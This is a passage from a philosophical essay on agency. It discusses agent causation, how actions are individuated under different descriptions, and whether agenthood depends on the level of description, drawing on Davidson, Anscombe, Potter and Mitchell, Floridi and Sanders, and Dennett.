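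Davidson would deny premise 3 instead. He compares saying that the heat caused Samantha to return to Patna with saying that the heat caused Samantha's return to Patna. The first suggests that she had little choice. The second doesn't, because something can cause her return without making her return. If this is right, finding an earlier cause for an action doesn't show that the action has a source other than the agent.

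Ryle also thought the worry was misplaced. He imagines a scientist who knows nothing of chess and sees the board only between moves. After working out how each piece moves, the scientist meets the players and pities them for being bound by unbreakable rules. The players laugh, because the rules govern every move without settling which moves they make. We can correctly explain why a bishop ended up on a white square by saying that it started on one and moves diagonally, or that the player wanted to drive off the opposing queen, and the two explanations are compatible.

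Ryle himself says that the laws of physics aren't much like the rules of chess. The difference matters because the rules leave a player many legal moves, while the laws of physics and the exact state of the player's body might leave only one. But the chess example still shows that we can't dismiss an explanation by reasons just because there is also an explanation of another kind.

Premise 3 also picks out the wrong things as sources. A uranium atom decays without anything to trigger it, so the causes of its decay go back no further than the atom. By that standard, the atom would be a better source than any person, since a person's actions have earlier causes in their upbringing. The premise does contain a reasonable demand, however. If the causes of a movement go back further than the person, we need some reason to treat the person, rather than an earlier or later cause, as the source.

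### The agent's own causing

In his 1971 essay "Agency", Davidson asks what an agent's causing an action could consist in. He considers only basic actions (he calls them "primitive"), because an agent brings about everything else by performing them. His argument is a dilemma, one side of which leads to a regress:

1. If an agent causes a basic action, the causing is either an event separate from the action or not a separate event.
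2. If it is a separate event and also an action, then the action we started with wasn't basic, and we have to ask what caused the new one.
3. If it is a separate event but not an action, then we have explained acting by a causing that isn't a doing, which is even more obscure.
4. If it isn't a separate event, then "the agent caused the action" tells us no more than "the agent performed the action".
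5. So agent causation doesn't explain what acting is.

*Agents and Their Actions* contains a reply that rejects the question. On this view, agents cause the results of their actions, not the actions themselves. When a woman raises her arm, she causes her arm to go up, but she doesn't also cause her raising of it. The question of whether her causing the action is a separate event or nothing therefore doesn't arise. Chisholm can say something similar, since his agent causes an event in the brain, not the action. But we can easily restate Davidson's worry to fit these views. If the woman's causing her arm to go up isn't a separate event, we still need to know how it differs from her arm's just going up.

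Chisholm had raised almost exactly this objection against his own view seven years before Davidson's essay. His answer is that in one case the person caused the event and in the other nobody did, although there was nothing the person *did* to cause it. He admits that this may not satisfy everyone, but argues that causation by events raises the same problem. If someone asks how one event causing another differs from merely preceding it, we can again say only that in one case it was the cause.

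This amounts to denying premise 4, and it is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks ordinary causation is perfectly clear. But Davidson's essay suggests a good answer. When we say that a brick broke a window, we can identify an event, the brick's motion, and look for evidence of a law connecting the motion of solid objects with the breaking of glass. When we say that an agent caused a basic action, there is no second event to identify and no law to look for. So even if we can't define either kind of causation, only ordinary causation helps us find out more.

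Chisholm also takes up Reid's suggestion that we get the idea of a cause from experience of our own power to produce effects. That may be how people acquire the idea, but it doesn't help us work out what to look for in a bacterium, because we can't share its experience, if it has any.

### Why the action happens when it does

The philosopher C. D. Broad raised a further difficulty in 1952. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, causation by a substance, such as a person, leaves the timing of the effect mysterious. (It is also unclear how the substance produces the effect.)

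Suppose a woman picks up the telephone at three o'clock. If the woman herself, and not any change in her, caused her hand to move, we can't explain why it moved then and not five minutes earlier, when she was also there. A spark can explain when a fire starts because the spark happens at a particular time. The events in a person's life also happen at particular times, but the person does not.

Timothy O'Connor, a modern defender of agent causation, argues in *Agent causation* that the theory is compatible with ordinary explanations of actions by reasons. A defender who accepts this can answer Broad by saying that the telephone's ringing at three gave the woman a reason to pick it up then. On this view, the ringing explains the timing, but the woman herself causes her hand to move.

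This is a good answer if she picks up the telephone at once. But if she lets it ring four times, she had the same reason to answer at the first ring as at the fourth. Something may have changed in between, such as her growing irritation, but then the irritation seems to have caused the movement. If nothing changed, the defender has to say that it was up to her when to answer and that there is no more to explain. People who already believe in agent causation may be content with that, but Broad was asking them to justify it.

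### The disappearing agent

Someone who finds these difficulties too great can go back to causation by desires and beliefs, but this raises the problem of the disappearing agent. On an event-causal account, a desire and a belief cause a movement, perhaps by way of an intention. The account includes only states of the person and events inside her, so she can seem to be just the place where they occur.

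In this general form the complaint isn't very convincing. When a woman digests her lunch, the process consists entirely of events in her stomach and gut, but nobody concludes that she isn't digesting it. Still, digesting isn't an action, so the comparison doesn't show what more is involved when she takes part in an action.

David Velleman proposed a more specific diagnosis in 1992, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. He noticed that people can disown the motives that move them. A smoker who is trying to quit may regard his craving as alien to him and still light a cigarette because of it. His own desire and belief cause the action and make sense of it. But Velleman argued that since the smoker could disown any such pair, they can't by themselves amount to his taking part in the action.

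Frankfurt suggested that people identify with a desire when they want it to move them to act. But the smoker might disown that higher-order desire too, and adding a still higher one wouldn't solve the problem, because the smoker could also disown that one.

Velleman rejected irreducible agent causation, so he looked for an attitude that could play the agent's part and that the agent couldn't disown. He proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. If the smoker asks whether he should act on this desire, he is looking for a reason, so the desire is already motivating him. This is an ingenious way to stop the series of ever higher desires, because he can't step back from this desire without relying on it.

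The philosopher Alfred Mele objects that a desire can't be the agent, since desires don't deliberate or decide, as agents do. This objection seems too literal, because Velleman means only that the desire has the agent's role in causing the action. Mele is more persuasive when he says that someone who takes part defectively still takes part. The smoker does light the cigarette, however half-heartedly. Mele suggests that the agent in such cases shrinks rather than disappears.

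A dog probably can't disown its desires and probably has no desire to act in accordance with reasons, but it still acts when it chases a ball. Velleman was interested in human action at its fullest. His solution may well explain what is missing when people act against themselves, but it doesn't give us a test of agency that a dog or a bacterium could pass.

### Eight criteria for a whole system to be a cause

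Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, try to show that a whole organism can cause things without being an unmoved mover. They want to answer three views that seem to leave it nothing to do. According to external determinism, the surroundings fix what the organism does. According to what they call horizontal reductionism, some part of the organism does all the causing, and they include event causation here because it credits the action to particular psychological states. According to vertical reductionism, the smallest physical constituents do all the causing. Potter and Mitchell propose eight criteria that together are supposed to answer these views:

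1. Thermodynamic autonomy: a physical boundary separates the system from its surroundings, and the system does work to stay out of equilibrium with them.
2. Persistence: the system lasts through time. Organisms do this by constantly rebuilding their organisation, whereas rocks just stay as they are.
3. Endogenous activity: the system is active from within and doesn't merely wait for stimuli.
4. Holistic integration: the parts depend on one another so much that no part settles by itself what the system does.
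5. Low-level indeterminacy: the exact state of the smallest constituents doesn't fix what happens next.
6. Multiple realisability: different arrangements of small parts can make up the same larger pattern and have the same effect.
7. Historicity: natural selection or learning explains why the system responds to patterns as it does.
8. Agent-level normativity: things are good or bad for the whole system and not just for its parts.

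They think that each of these comes in degrees, so different organisms will have different profiles.

Brain scans provide some of the evidence for endogenous activity. Activity specific to a task typically amounts to only 1–2 per cent of the background activity in the relevant areas, which suggests that a stimulus adjusts activity already under way. Potter and Mitchell's example of integration is a bacterium that swims towards food. A receptor detects the food and sends a chemical signal that affects the flagellum, but the cell's metabolic state alters how this chain works, so the same stimulus can lead to different swimming. They conclude that it is wrong to single out the chain as the cause.

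That conclusion is only partly justified. The evidence shows that the rest of the cell helps cause the swimming, but it doesn't show that the signalling chain has no causal power of its own. Similarly, whether a match lights depends on how much oxygen there is, but striking the match is still a cause of the flame.

Potter and Mitchell have a better argument against the view that only the smallest constituents are causes. A neuron typically fires if enough signals reach it within a short time, and the exact timing of each signal often doesn't matter. Suppose a pattern of activity A leads to a result X, and A can consist of any of the detailed states A′, A″ and A‴. If the actual state was A′ and we replace it with A″, X still happens. If we replace it with a state that belongs to a different pattern, X may not happen. So X depends on the pattern rather than on the particular detailed state,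 though the pattern isn't an extra force alongside the neurons. Similarly, if a motion needs sixty votes and gets seventy, it passes because enough people voted for it, whoever they were.

But systems that aren't agents also have multiply realisable states. Countless arrangements of air molecules add up to a temperature of 19 degrees, and any of them will make the thermostat switch on. Potter and Mitchell therefore rely on history to explain why some patterns give an organism reasons. Bacteria move towards a certain chemical because moving towards it helped their ancestors to survive, and this history makes the chemical mean something good to them. Since it was whole bacteria that survived or died, the meaning belongs to the whole bacterium and not to its receptor. Potter and Mitchell say that when an animal's beliefs, desires and intentions work as an integrated whole with this kind of history,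 that "just is agent causation".

Potter and Mitchell's account of agent causation is very different from Chisholm's, in which the agent causes an event that no other event causes. Their agent causes things through its own states. They insist that an intention does nothing by itself and that the agent's having the intention is what matters. Davidson could agree, because a person's having an intention is the sort of state that event-causal theories cite. Their view differs from his mainly in that it includes the whole organised system and its past, while he picks out a belief and a desire.

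Their view is therefore less dramatic than its name suggests, but it avoids the main objections to agent causation. Broad's question about timing is easy to answer, because the woman's body and brain are in a different state at three o'clock than at five to three. Davidson's dilemma also loses its force. The agent's causing a movement isn't a separate event, but saying that the whole system caused it is still informative, because it means that neither an outside signal nor an isolated part was enough to produce it.

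### Does the chain of causes stop at the organism?

If an organism is active from within, we can't trace everything it does to the stimulus it has just received, but we can still trace its inner activity to yesterday's food, its genes and its earlier experiences. Potter and Mitchell make that tracing easier by adding historicity, because they hold that an organism owes its causal power to its own past and to the successes and failures of ancestors it didn't choose. Someone who thinks a source must have no earlier causes would object that they have only moved the problem from the organism's present surroundings to its history.

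If quantum events are truly random, earlier causes are never quite sufficient, and premise 1 in the argument from earlier causes is false. Potter and Mitchell don't claim that randomness alone makes anything an agent, but they think higher-level causation requires it. Their argument about neurons doesn't support that requirement. It compares the effects of changing the pattern with the effects of changing only the details, and this comparison would give the same result even if every event had a sufficient cause.

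Their account works better as a reply to premise 3, which holds that any stopping place other than a first cause is arbitrary. They can say that we should stop at the organism because that is where signals become good or bad for something and many influences combine to settle a response. This is a much better reason for stopping than the absence of earlier causes. It excludes the uranium atom and the hurricane, which keeps itself going but has no ancestors whose fate shaped its responses.

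The account has some drawbacks. Like Dretske's, it rules out agency in an exact copy of an organism that came together by chance and had no relevant history. It also relies on natural selection to determine which whole is the agent. Potter and Mitchell explain that most cells in an animal's body no longer reproduce directly and pass on their genes only through egg and sperm cells, which is why the animal is the agent and its cells aren't. But a sterile worker bee relies on the queen in much the same way. By that reasoning, the colony should be the agent and the bee only a part of it, yet a bee that flies off to find flowers is surely acting.

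### Agenthood and free will

Potter and Mitchell regard agent causation as necessary but not sufficient for free will. They suggest that an agent acts for its own reasons, whereas free will also requires a capacity to reason about those reasons. In *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*, Potter (2025) also treats free choice separately, arguing that modern physics doesn't support the view that history fixes our choices in advance, and that some indeterminacy in a decision needn't make it a matter of luck.

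The regress of earlier causes bears mainly on these questions about freedom. To decide whether Cato deserves praise, or the man with the gun deserves blame, we may need to know where his character came from and whether he could have done otherwise, but we don't need to know this to decide whether he acts. Even if all of a woman's desires had causes in her childhood, her raising her arm would still differ from somebody else lifting it. The regress counts against origination as a test for agenthood only if a source must be a first cause, and on that reading the test already fails because the uranium atom passes it.

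The regress of acts of will is more relevant to agenthood, since it rules out some natural ways of stating the origination criterion. We can't define an action as a movement that the system initiates, chooses or controls if initiating, choosing and controlling are themselves actions. A definition in terms of beliefs and desires avoids the regress. So does one in terms of feedback, if it explains the feedback without mentioning someone who makes the corrections.

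Davidson's dilemma is the most serious objection to using origination as a test of agency, at least if origination means causation by an agent in Chisholm's sense. To apply that test, we would already have to know which things are agents. Chisholm says that the man caused an event in his brain and that the dam did not cause its own collapse in this way, but he does not explain how to tell whether a bacterium is more like the man or the dam.

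## Actions under different descriptions

Before looking for the source of an action, we need to know which action we mean. The man with the gun in Chisholm's example bent his finger, pulled a trigger, fired a shot and hit somebody. It isn't obvious whether he did four things or one thing with four descriptions, or whether he meant to do all of them.

### The man at the pump

In Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a man at a pump moves his arm up and down. He is pumping water into the supply of a house. Somebody has poisoned the water, so the man is also poisoning the people who live there. Meanwhile he is contracting various muscles and tapping out a rhythm with the pump handle.

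Suppose he knows about the poison and wants these people dead. Anscombe works out what he is doing intentionally by asking him "Why?" He is moving his arm because he is pumping, pumping because he is replenishing the supply, and replenishing the supply because he wants to poison the household. If we ask why he is contracting a particular muscle in his forearm, he will probably answer that he didn't know he was. In that case his action isn't intentional under that description.

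The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* points out that the answer to "Why?" is often a further description of the same action. But an answer can also give a future aim. If the man hopes that better people will come to power once the household is dead, he isn't yet bringing them to power, and his answer gives only the intention with which he acts.

His giving an answer is not enough, though. According to Anscombe, someone does one thing to bring about another only if he couldn't keep that intention while accepting that the first won't bring about the second. A man who agrees that the poison has lost its strength but carries on pumping as before is pumping for some other reason.

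If the man does not know about the poison, his arm moves in the same way and the household still dies. He has poisoned them, but not intentionally, even though he pumped the water intentionally.

### One action or several?

Anscombe and Davidson hold that one action can have many descriptions. *Anscombe's Intention*, from God and the Good Life, quotes an example in which a man knows that he is sawing a plank, but not that the plank is oak or that it belongs to Smith. Sawing the plank and sawing Smith's plank are the same action.

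Moving an arm and poisoning a household seem quite different. The philosopher Elijah Millgram compares a series of such actions to Russian dolls, each inside a larger one. Alvin Goldman argued in 1970 that the actions are separate and that earlier ones generate later ones. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, you turn on a light and thereby alert a burglar. Goldman counts two actions here, while Davidson counts one.

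The word "by" provides a good argument for counting two actions. You alerted the burglar by turning on the light, but you didn't turn on the light by alerting the burglar. If these were one action, it seems that "by" should work in both directions. However, "by" may connect descriptions rather than actions. A runner can break a record by running a mile in under four minutes, and doesn't run the mile by breaking the record, but there is only one run.

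Pietroski (1998), in *Actions, Adjuncts, and Agency*, raises a harder problem about phrases that say how someone did something. John Wilkes Booth shot Abraham Lincoln with a pistol by pulling the trigger, but he pulled the trigger with his finger, not with the pistol. If such phrases describe events, as Davidson thinks, then the shooting and the pulling seem to be different events. Pietroski still wants to say that Booth performed one action, so he proposes that a shooting is a complex event made up of the action and some of its effects.

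Davidson's main argument for counting one action concerns a queen who kills a king by moving her hand to pour poison into his ear. If moving her hand had caused a separate action of killing him, she would have caused herself to kill the king, which isn't what happened. The movement was also enough to cause his death, so once she had made it, she had nothing left to do. Davidson concludes that moving her hand was doing something that caused the king's death, and that doing this was killing him. He says that we only ever move our bodies and "the rest is up to nature", though he later noted that this is misleading out of context.

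In *Agents and Their Actions* (1998), Maria Alvarez and John Hyman reply that Davidson assumes what he needs to prove. The queen caused a death if and only if she did something that caused a death, but it doesn't follow that moving her hand was the same action as causing the death. When a white billiard ball strikes a red one, nothing else needs to happen for the red ball to start moving, yet the collision and the red ball's movement are two events.

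On their view, an action is an agent's causing of an event, which they call the action's result, and two descriptions pick out the same action if and only if the result is the same. Someone who opens a trapdoor by pulling a lever therefore performs two actions, because the lever's movement and the trapdoor's opening are different events. But if Fred is the Secretary of State, making Fred blush and making the Secretary of State blush are one action. This seems better than Goldman's way of counting, which would treat singing and singing loudly as two actions even when there is only one song.

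### When does a killing take place?

Suppose the queen poisons the king on Tuesday and he dies on Thursday. If the killing was the movement of her hand, it was over on Tuesday, and she killed him two days before he died. Anscombe recognised a similar difficulty about the man at the pump. If he is poisoning the household, we should be able to say when he does it.

Davidson can reply that we often describe an event by what happens later. A president's birth takes place decades before anyone can correctly call it the birth of a president. Similarly, the killing took place on Tuesday, but nobody could correctly call it a killing until Thursday. This explains why it would be wrong to announce on Wednesday that the queen has killed the king. It still sounds odd, though, to say afterwards that she killed him on Tuesday.

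Saying that the killing lasted from Tuesday to Thursday is no better, because if the queen herself died on Wednesday, part of her action would take place after her death. Alvarez and Hyman suggest a less precise answer, that she killed him last week in Denmark. Anyone who wants more detail can ask when and where she poisoned him, and when and where he died. It is hard to think of anything about the killing that those two answers leave out. The dispute seems to be about how to count actions, since both sides agree on what the queen did and what came of it.

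### The accordion effect

The philosopher Joel Feinberg noticed that we can describe an action so that it includes its effects or leaves them out, much as one stretches or squeezes an accordion. In Davidson's example, a man moves his finger and flicks a switch, which turns on a light, illuminates a room and alerts a prowler. We can say that the man did all of these things, whether or not he meant to. Feinberg sometimes wrote as though the action itself grew longer. Davidson objects that only the description grows, because one event can't last for two different lengths of time.

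Davidson regards the accordion effect as a mark of agency. If Jones swings a bat, which strikes a ball, which breaks a window, we say that Jones broke the window, but not that the bat did. In another example, a naval officer presses a button to order a cup of tea, but the button fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. The officer has sunk the *Bismarck*, but if a wave had thrown him against the button, we wouldn't count him as the agent, even though the ship would have sunk just the same.

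The effect is weaker when another person's action comes in between. If Jones gets Smith to shoot Clifford, we don't say that Jones shot Clifford, and we may hesitate to say that Jones killed him.

The accordion effect isn't a reliable mark of agency, because we also say that the ball broke the window. Davidson explains that this is short for saying that the ball's motion caused the breakage. But he also thinks "the queen killed the king" is short for saying that something she did caused his death, so both sentences are short for much the same kind of claim. We can also say that a hurricane brought down a power line, blacked out a town and spoiled the food in people's freezers, though a hurricane has no intentions. Davidson admits that the test works only in some cases, and that it doesn't explain what makes a basic action an action.

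### Intentional under some description

Davidson has a stricter test, on which an event is a person's action if and only if the person did it intentionally under some description. He illustrates this with three ways of spilling coffee:

- A man spills his coffee on purpose. This is an action, and it is intentional under the description "spilling the coffee".
- He deliberately empties his cup, thinking that it contains tea. Spilling the coffee is still his action, because it is the same event as emptying the cup, which he did intentionally.
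- Somebody jiggles his hand and the coffee spills. He did nothing intentionally, so the spill isn't his action.

The test also works well for mistakes. Nobody can intentionally misread a sign, though they can pretend to. Misreading is still an action because it is a way of reading the sign, and the person reads the sign intentionally.

On this account, someone acts if what they do is intentional under at least one description. Whether they acted therefore doesn't depend on how we describe what they did, although whether they did it intentionally does. Whether a system's being an agent depends on how we describe it is a separate question. Goldman counts actions differently, but this changes little here because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he requires every action either to be intentional or to result from one that is.

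The test explains action only by relying on a closely related notion, and Davidson calls it disappointing to analyse "the obscure by appeal to the more obscure". The test also seems to exclude too much. Alvarez and Hyman hold that some human actions aren't intentional under any description. A plausible example is a woman who scratches her ear without noticing while she reads. Davidson could say that she intended to relieve an itch, but the scratching may be the only evidence of that intention.

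### What does the thermostat do?

On a cold evening, a thermostat's strip bends, a contact closes, the heating comes on and the room stays at about 20 degrees. The accordion effect applies here, since we can say that the thermostat closed the contact, turned on the heating, kept the room warm and stopped the pipes from freezing. But none of these is an action on Davidson's stricter test, because nothing the thermostat did was intentional under any description.

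The thermostat doesn't meet Anscombe's condition for acting in order to warm the room, because it would close the contact even if it were wired to a cooler. Somebody who took McCarthy's ascription of a goal literally might still say that it warmed the room intentionally. By Davidson's reasoning, it would then also be the agent of everything that followed from the same event, including a higher gas bill.

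Alvarez and Hyman count far more things as agents. They think that to act is to exercise a power to make something happen, so acid acts when it dissolves zinc and the sun acts when it bleaches a curtain. Richard Taylor, who had criticised the 1943 paper about purpose, later argued that inanimate things are only ever acted upon. Alvarez and Hyman answer that a thing is active or passive only in relation to a particular action, as a boxer is active when he lands a punch and passive when he takes one. Taylor also argued that it is never "up to" the acid whether it dissolves the zinc. They agree that the acid can't choose whether to use its power, but reply that it still has the power and uses it.

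Applied to the thermostat, the two accounts give these results:

| What happens | Davidson | Alvarez and Hyman |
|---|---|---|
| The strip bends | Not an action | Probably an action of the cold air, which makes the strip bend |
| The contact closes | Not an action | An action of the thermostat, or perhaps only of its strip |
| The heating comes on | Not an action | An action of the thermostat |
| The room stays at about 20 degrees | Not an action | Doubtful |

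Alvarez and Hyman distinguish the actions of a complex thing from those of its parts, so it is unclear whether the thermostat or only a part of it closes the contact. They admit that this distinction may be vague even for people, since they aren't sure whether a person or only part of the person's body contracts a muscle. There is a different reason to doubt that the thermostat brings about the room's staying warm. They allow that an agent can bring about a state of affairs, but only by causing it to begin. If the room was already at about 20 degrees, the thermostat doesn't cause that state to begin, so it may be better to say that it turns the heating on many times over the evening.

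Alvarez and Hyman accept that there is agency throughout the natural world, and regard intentional agency as one special kind. Their view is therefore close to the very broad sense of "agent", which includes rolling rocks as well as bacteria. Davidson's test is close to the narrow sense, which probably excludes both, so neither view distinguishes a bacterium from a rock.

### Which description do people choose?

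The psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner developed action identification theory, which explains how people describe their own actions to themselves. Like the philosophers, they rely on the word "by". One description is at a higher level than another if it makes sense to say that a person does the first by doing the second. For example, people prepare for guests by cleaning the house, and clean the house by washing the floors.

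According to the theory, people guide an action by whichever description is uppermost in their minds. They prefer a high-level description, but switch to a lower one if they can't keep the action going with the higher one in mind. While thinking about details, they are open to a high-level description that may differ from the one they started with.

Interviews about getting married followed this pattern. A month before their wedding, people tended to describe getting married as expressing their love, while those questioned the day before tended to mention details such as hiring a photographer. People questioned a month after the wedding were more likely to describe it as "getting problems".

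Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues (1984), in *The Emergence of Action*, tested the theory on 40 students who drank coffee every day. Some drank from an ordinary cup, and the others from a cup fastened to a tin can full of rocks, about 20 centimetres high and weighing half a kilogram. The experimenters expected the awkward cup to make students think about the details of drinking. In a separate check with 32 students, low-level descriptions such as "swallowing" made up 55 per cent of the total ratings with the awkward cup and 43 per cent with the ordinary one.

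After drinking, each student filled in a leading questionnaire. One version suggested that coffee makes people seek stimulation, and the other that it makes them avoid it. (The coffee was decaffeinated in every case.) The students then listened to music through headphones for eight minutes and adjusted the volume, while the experimenters secretly recorded their settings on a scale from 1 to 7. The average settings were:

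| What the questionnaire suggested about coffee | Ordinary cup | Awkward cup |
|---|---|---|
| It makes people seek stimulation | 4.22 | 5.47 |
| It makes people avoid stimulation | 5.20 | 4.03 |

Students with awkward cups followed the suggestion, as predicted. The effect of the questionnaire depended on the cup, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. But the evidence is limited because the four groups had only 8 to 13 people each. Part of the pattern also comes from students with ordinary cups, who leaned the opposite way from the suggestion. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the theory doesn't explain why it would occur.

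The experiment doesn't help to settle how many actions there are, because turning up the music is a further action, not drinking coffee under another description. If Wegner and colleagues are right, how people describe what they are doing affects what they do next. The thermostat doesn't describe what it is doing, and it will switch the heating off at 21 degrees whether we say it is opening a contact or saving gas.

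## Whether agenthood depends on the level of description

Whether something is an agent may depend on how we describe it, even if a person's action stays an action under every description. A complete list of the positions and movements of a bacterium's molecules would leave out nothing physical, but it wouldn't mention food, swimming or goals. A reader might not notice that the list described an agent, which raises the question of whether agenthood belongs to the bacterium or only to a certain way of describing it.

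### Observables and levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders developed their method of abstraction while trying to define agents. They start from observables, each of which is a variable together with the set of values it can take and a statement of what it stands for. Someone who records people's heights in feet and someone who records them in metres are using different observables, even if both write *h*. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. For a wine, a taster's level might include colour and acidity, while a buyer's might include price and vintage.

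A system's behaviour at a given level of description is a condition that specifies which combinations of values can occur. If each of four traffic lights at a crossroads can be red, amber or green, there are 3⁴ = 81 combinations, but working lights are never all green.

Changing the observables can change how a system seems to behave. Suppose we watch a game of chess but can see only which column each piece is in. A bishop moving diagonally then looks just like a rook moving sideways, and captures seem to happen at random. If we combine this view with one that shows only the rows, we recover the whole game.

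For the same reason, Floridi and Sanders call something an agent only at a stated level.

### What an observer can miss

Floridi and Sanders say that whether a rock counts as interactive depends on how long and how closely we observe it. The rock doesn't seem to respond to anything if we watch it with the naked eye for ten seconds from ten metres away. But over a day it absorbs heat from the sun and gives it off at night, and over a much longer period it erodes.

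But the rock is absorbing sunlight during those ten seconds too, and the observer has missed it. Floridi and Sanders point out elsewhere that a model of a single coin toss can't represent whether the coin is fair. Yet a coin's fairness doesn't depend on how often we toss it. Likewise, it seems better to say that a ten-second glance doesn't settle whether the rock is interactive.

Their pendulum, which becomes adaptive once we take air resistance into account, raises a different problem. If air resistance is proportional to speed, the angle θ of a pendulum making small swings obeys

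θ″ = −(g/L)θ − kθ′,

where θ′ is how fast the angle is changing, θ″ is how fast θ′ is changing, g is the strength of gravity, L is the pendulum's length and k is the strength of the resistance. When k is more than 0, the swings get smaller. Someone who thinks of the size of the swing as part of the pendulum's rule will say that the rule is changing. But the equation stays the same throughout, so someone who thinks of the size of the swing as part of the pendulum's state will say that nothing has adapted. The pendulum's whistling is an even odder reason to call it interactive, because the whistle is an effect on the air and not a response to a stimulus.

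The most important example is the learning program, which stops looking adaptive once we see its code. Floridi and Sanders describe the user's level and the programmer's as "at variance". But suppose the program chooses moves using stored numbers, which it updates after each game by a fixed formula. Its rule for choosing moves then changes under an updating rule that stays the same, and a user and a programmer can agree on both facts. If fixed underlying rules prevented a system from adapting, a complete theory of neurons might show that people never learn.

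Critics have objected that there are no natural levels of abstraction, and that the level Floridi and Sanders use to identify moral agents is too artificial and too simple to characterise morality. Floridi and Sanders accept part of this, remarking that "Nature does not know about LoAs either". But they argue that levels can be ranked by how well they fit together, how fully they use the available data, and how well they explain and predict. By that standard, watching the rock all day is better than glancing at it. However, the ranking depends on what we want to explain. A programmer's level contains more information than a user's, but it may be much less convenient for predicting which move the program will play.

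### The four choices in a reference frame

Abel and colleagues argue more generally that agenthood depends on a reference frame. They modify Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency by treating adaptation as a separate condition, and argue that each of the four resulting conditions requires a prior choice. These choices together make up the reference frame.

- **Boundary.** We have to decide what belongs to the system. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person is holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. Similarly, we could take a learning program to include its whole neural network and its random-number generator, or only the network's last few layers. The program's best policy may depend on which we choose.
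- **Source of action.** A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it isn't the source of its fall, whereas a bird is the source of its flapping. But the verdict of Kenton and colleagues' method depends on the modeller's choice of variables.
- **Goal.** Their broken thermostat always sets the room to 20 degrees, so we need a principle for deciding whether that is a meaningful goal.
- **Adaptation.** A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs. It is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but not if the policy itself has to change.

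Abel and colleagues conclude that any measurement of a system's agency is relative to a reference frame, and they expect this to hold however we define agency. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and acknowledge that they have neither formally defined a reference frame nor proved their claim.

### Are the choices arbitrary?

The choice of boundary is the least troubling. If a man weighs 80 kilograms and his stick weighs 1, "How much does it weigh?" has two possible answers, depending on whether "it" includes the stick. This doesn't show that weight depends on a frame in any interesting sense. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their argument doesn't rest on the boundary alone.

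The choice of variables can hide an agent, as it can hide anything else. A model with no variable for smoking can't show that smoking causes cancer, but it still does. It would be more worrying if two equally complete models gave different results about whether something was an agent. The "mechanism" labels in Kenton and colleagues' method caused roughly this problem, but MacDermott and colleagues dropped the labels rather than conclude that agenthood was relative.

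In every frame, the fixed policy responds to its inputs and doesn't change its rule for responding. We still have to decide which of these properties agenthood requires, but that seems to be a question about what we mean by "agent", which further facts about the policy wouldn't answer.

Goals are the hardest case. The broken thermostat may just have a stuck dial and otherwise work, or it may send the same signal whatever the temperature. We can find out which by opening a window on a cold day. But the experiment doesn't show whether "always send this signal" is a goal. To rule that out we need a principle, such as that a system pursues a goal only if it would correct some departures from it. This principle isn't arbitrary, because a goal that makes no difference to how a system responds doesn't help to explain its behaviour. But it may well be too vague to settle whether a bacterium that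 can't correct for a reversed flagellum is pursuing a goal, so the argument that agenthood depends on the level of description is more convincing for borderline cases than for rocks.

Abel and colleagues' premises are also weaker than their conclusion. They claim only that, in some cases, two plausible choices of variables lead to different verdicts about the source of action. Their claim about adaptation covers many systems. Neither claim shows that the agenthood of every system depends on the frame. A system also needs all four properties to be an agent, so if a rock has no goal in any reasonable frame, it isn't an agent in any reasonable frame, however much the verdicts on the other properties vary. Abel and colleagues could reply that calling a frame "reasonable" requires a further choice, which is true, but there can be good reasons for that choice.

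### What it would mean for agenthood to be relative

Agenthood could be relative without being a matter of opinion, as velocity is. A woman sitting on a train may be at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. Neither description is better, but everyone who measures her speed relative to the track should get the same answer.

*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) takes roughly this view. Before testing for an agent, one has to state what counts as outside the system, which large-scale features count as objects, how far ahead to look, and what policy maintains those objects. The paper compares systems only when these choices match, and denies that agenthood's dependence on them is "an arbitrary observer effect".

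If we know how fast the train is moving along the track and how fast the woman is walking along the train, we can add the two to find her velocity relative to the track. Abel and colleagues haven't yet provided a comparable rule for converting a verdict about agency from one frame to another, and neither has anyone else. Without a precise definition of a frame, it is also hard to tell whether anything is an agent in every frame.

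Floridi and Sanders think that some frames are better than others. This is a different view, since the track isn't a better frame than the train. If one frame were clearly the best for judging agenthood, we could simply call anything that counts as an agent in that frame an agent, without mentioning the frame. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a good guide.

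Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, propose that the system itself can supply the right level of detail, which they call internal coarse-graining. A cell's signalling network contains an enormous number of possible kinds of molecule, but the cell reacts to only some of the differences between them. Those are the differences that matter to the cell, whichever ones a biologist records. The bacterium *E. coli*, for example, suppresses its respiration genes when the temperature rises, because in its usual surroundings warmth means that oxygen will soon run out.

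This is a good reason to deny that every choice of grain is arbitrary. But a thermostat's metal strip also responds to temperature, regardless of where individual air molecules are. Horibe and Suzuki don't think internal coarse-graining is enough for full agency, and they also find it in some artificial systems. They distinguish organisms from these systems because organisms generate their own goals, whereas designers assign goals to machines. Their view therefore brings back the question of whose goals a system pursues.

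A more radical conclusion is that there is no fact of the matter about whether something is an agent, even after we have compared all the frames. On this view, two observers could disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent without either being wrong. Rajcic and Søgaard come close to saying this about goals.

### Real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tries to show how a pattern can be objective even though people need a particular point of view to see it. He prints six pictures of 900 dots each. A program made each picture by adding random noise to a row of black and white bars.

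We could send an exact copy of a picture by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits. If few of the dots are wrong, describing the bars and then listing the exceptions takes fewer bits. If the program flips each dot with a probability of 10 per cent, an efficient code needs about 420 bits on average to list the exceptions. At 25 per cent it needs about 730, and at 50 per cent it needs all 900. According to Dennett, a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

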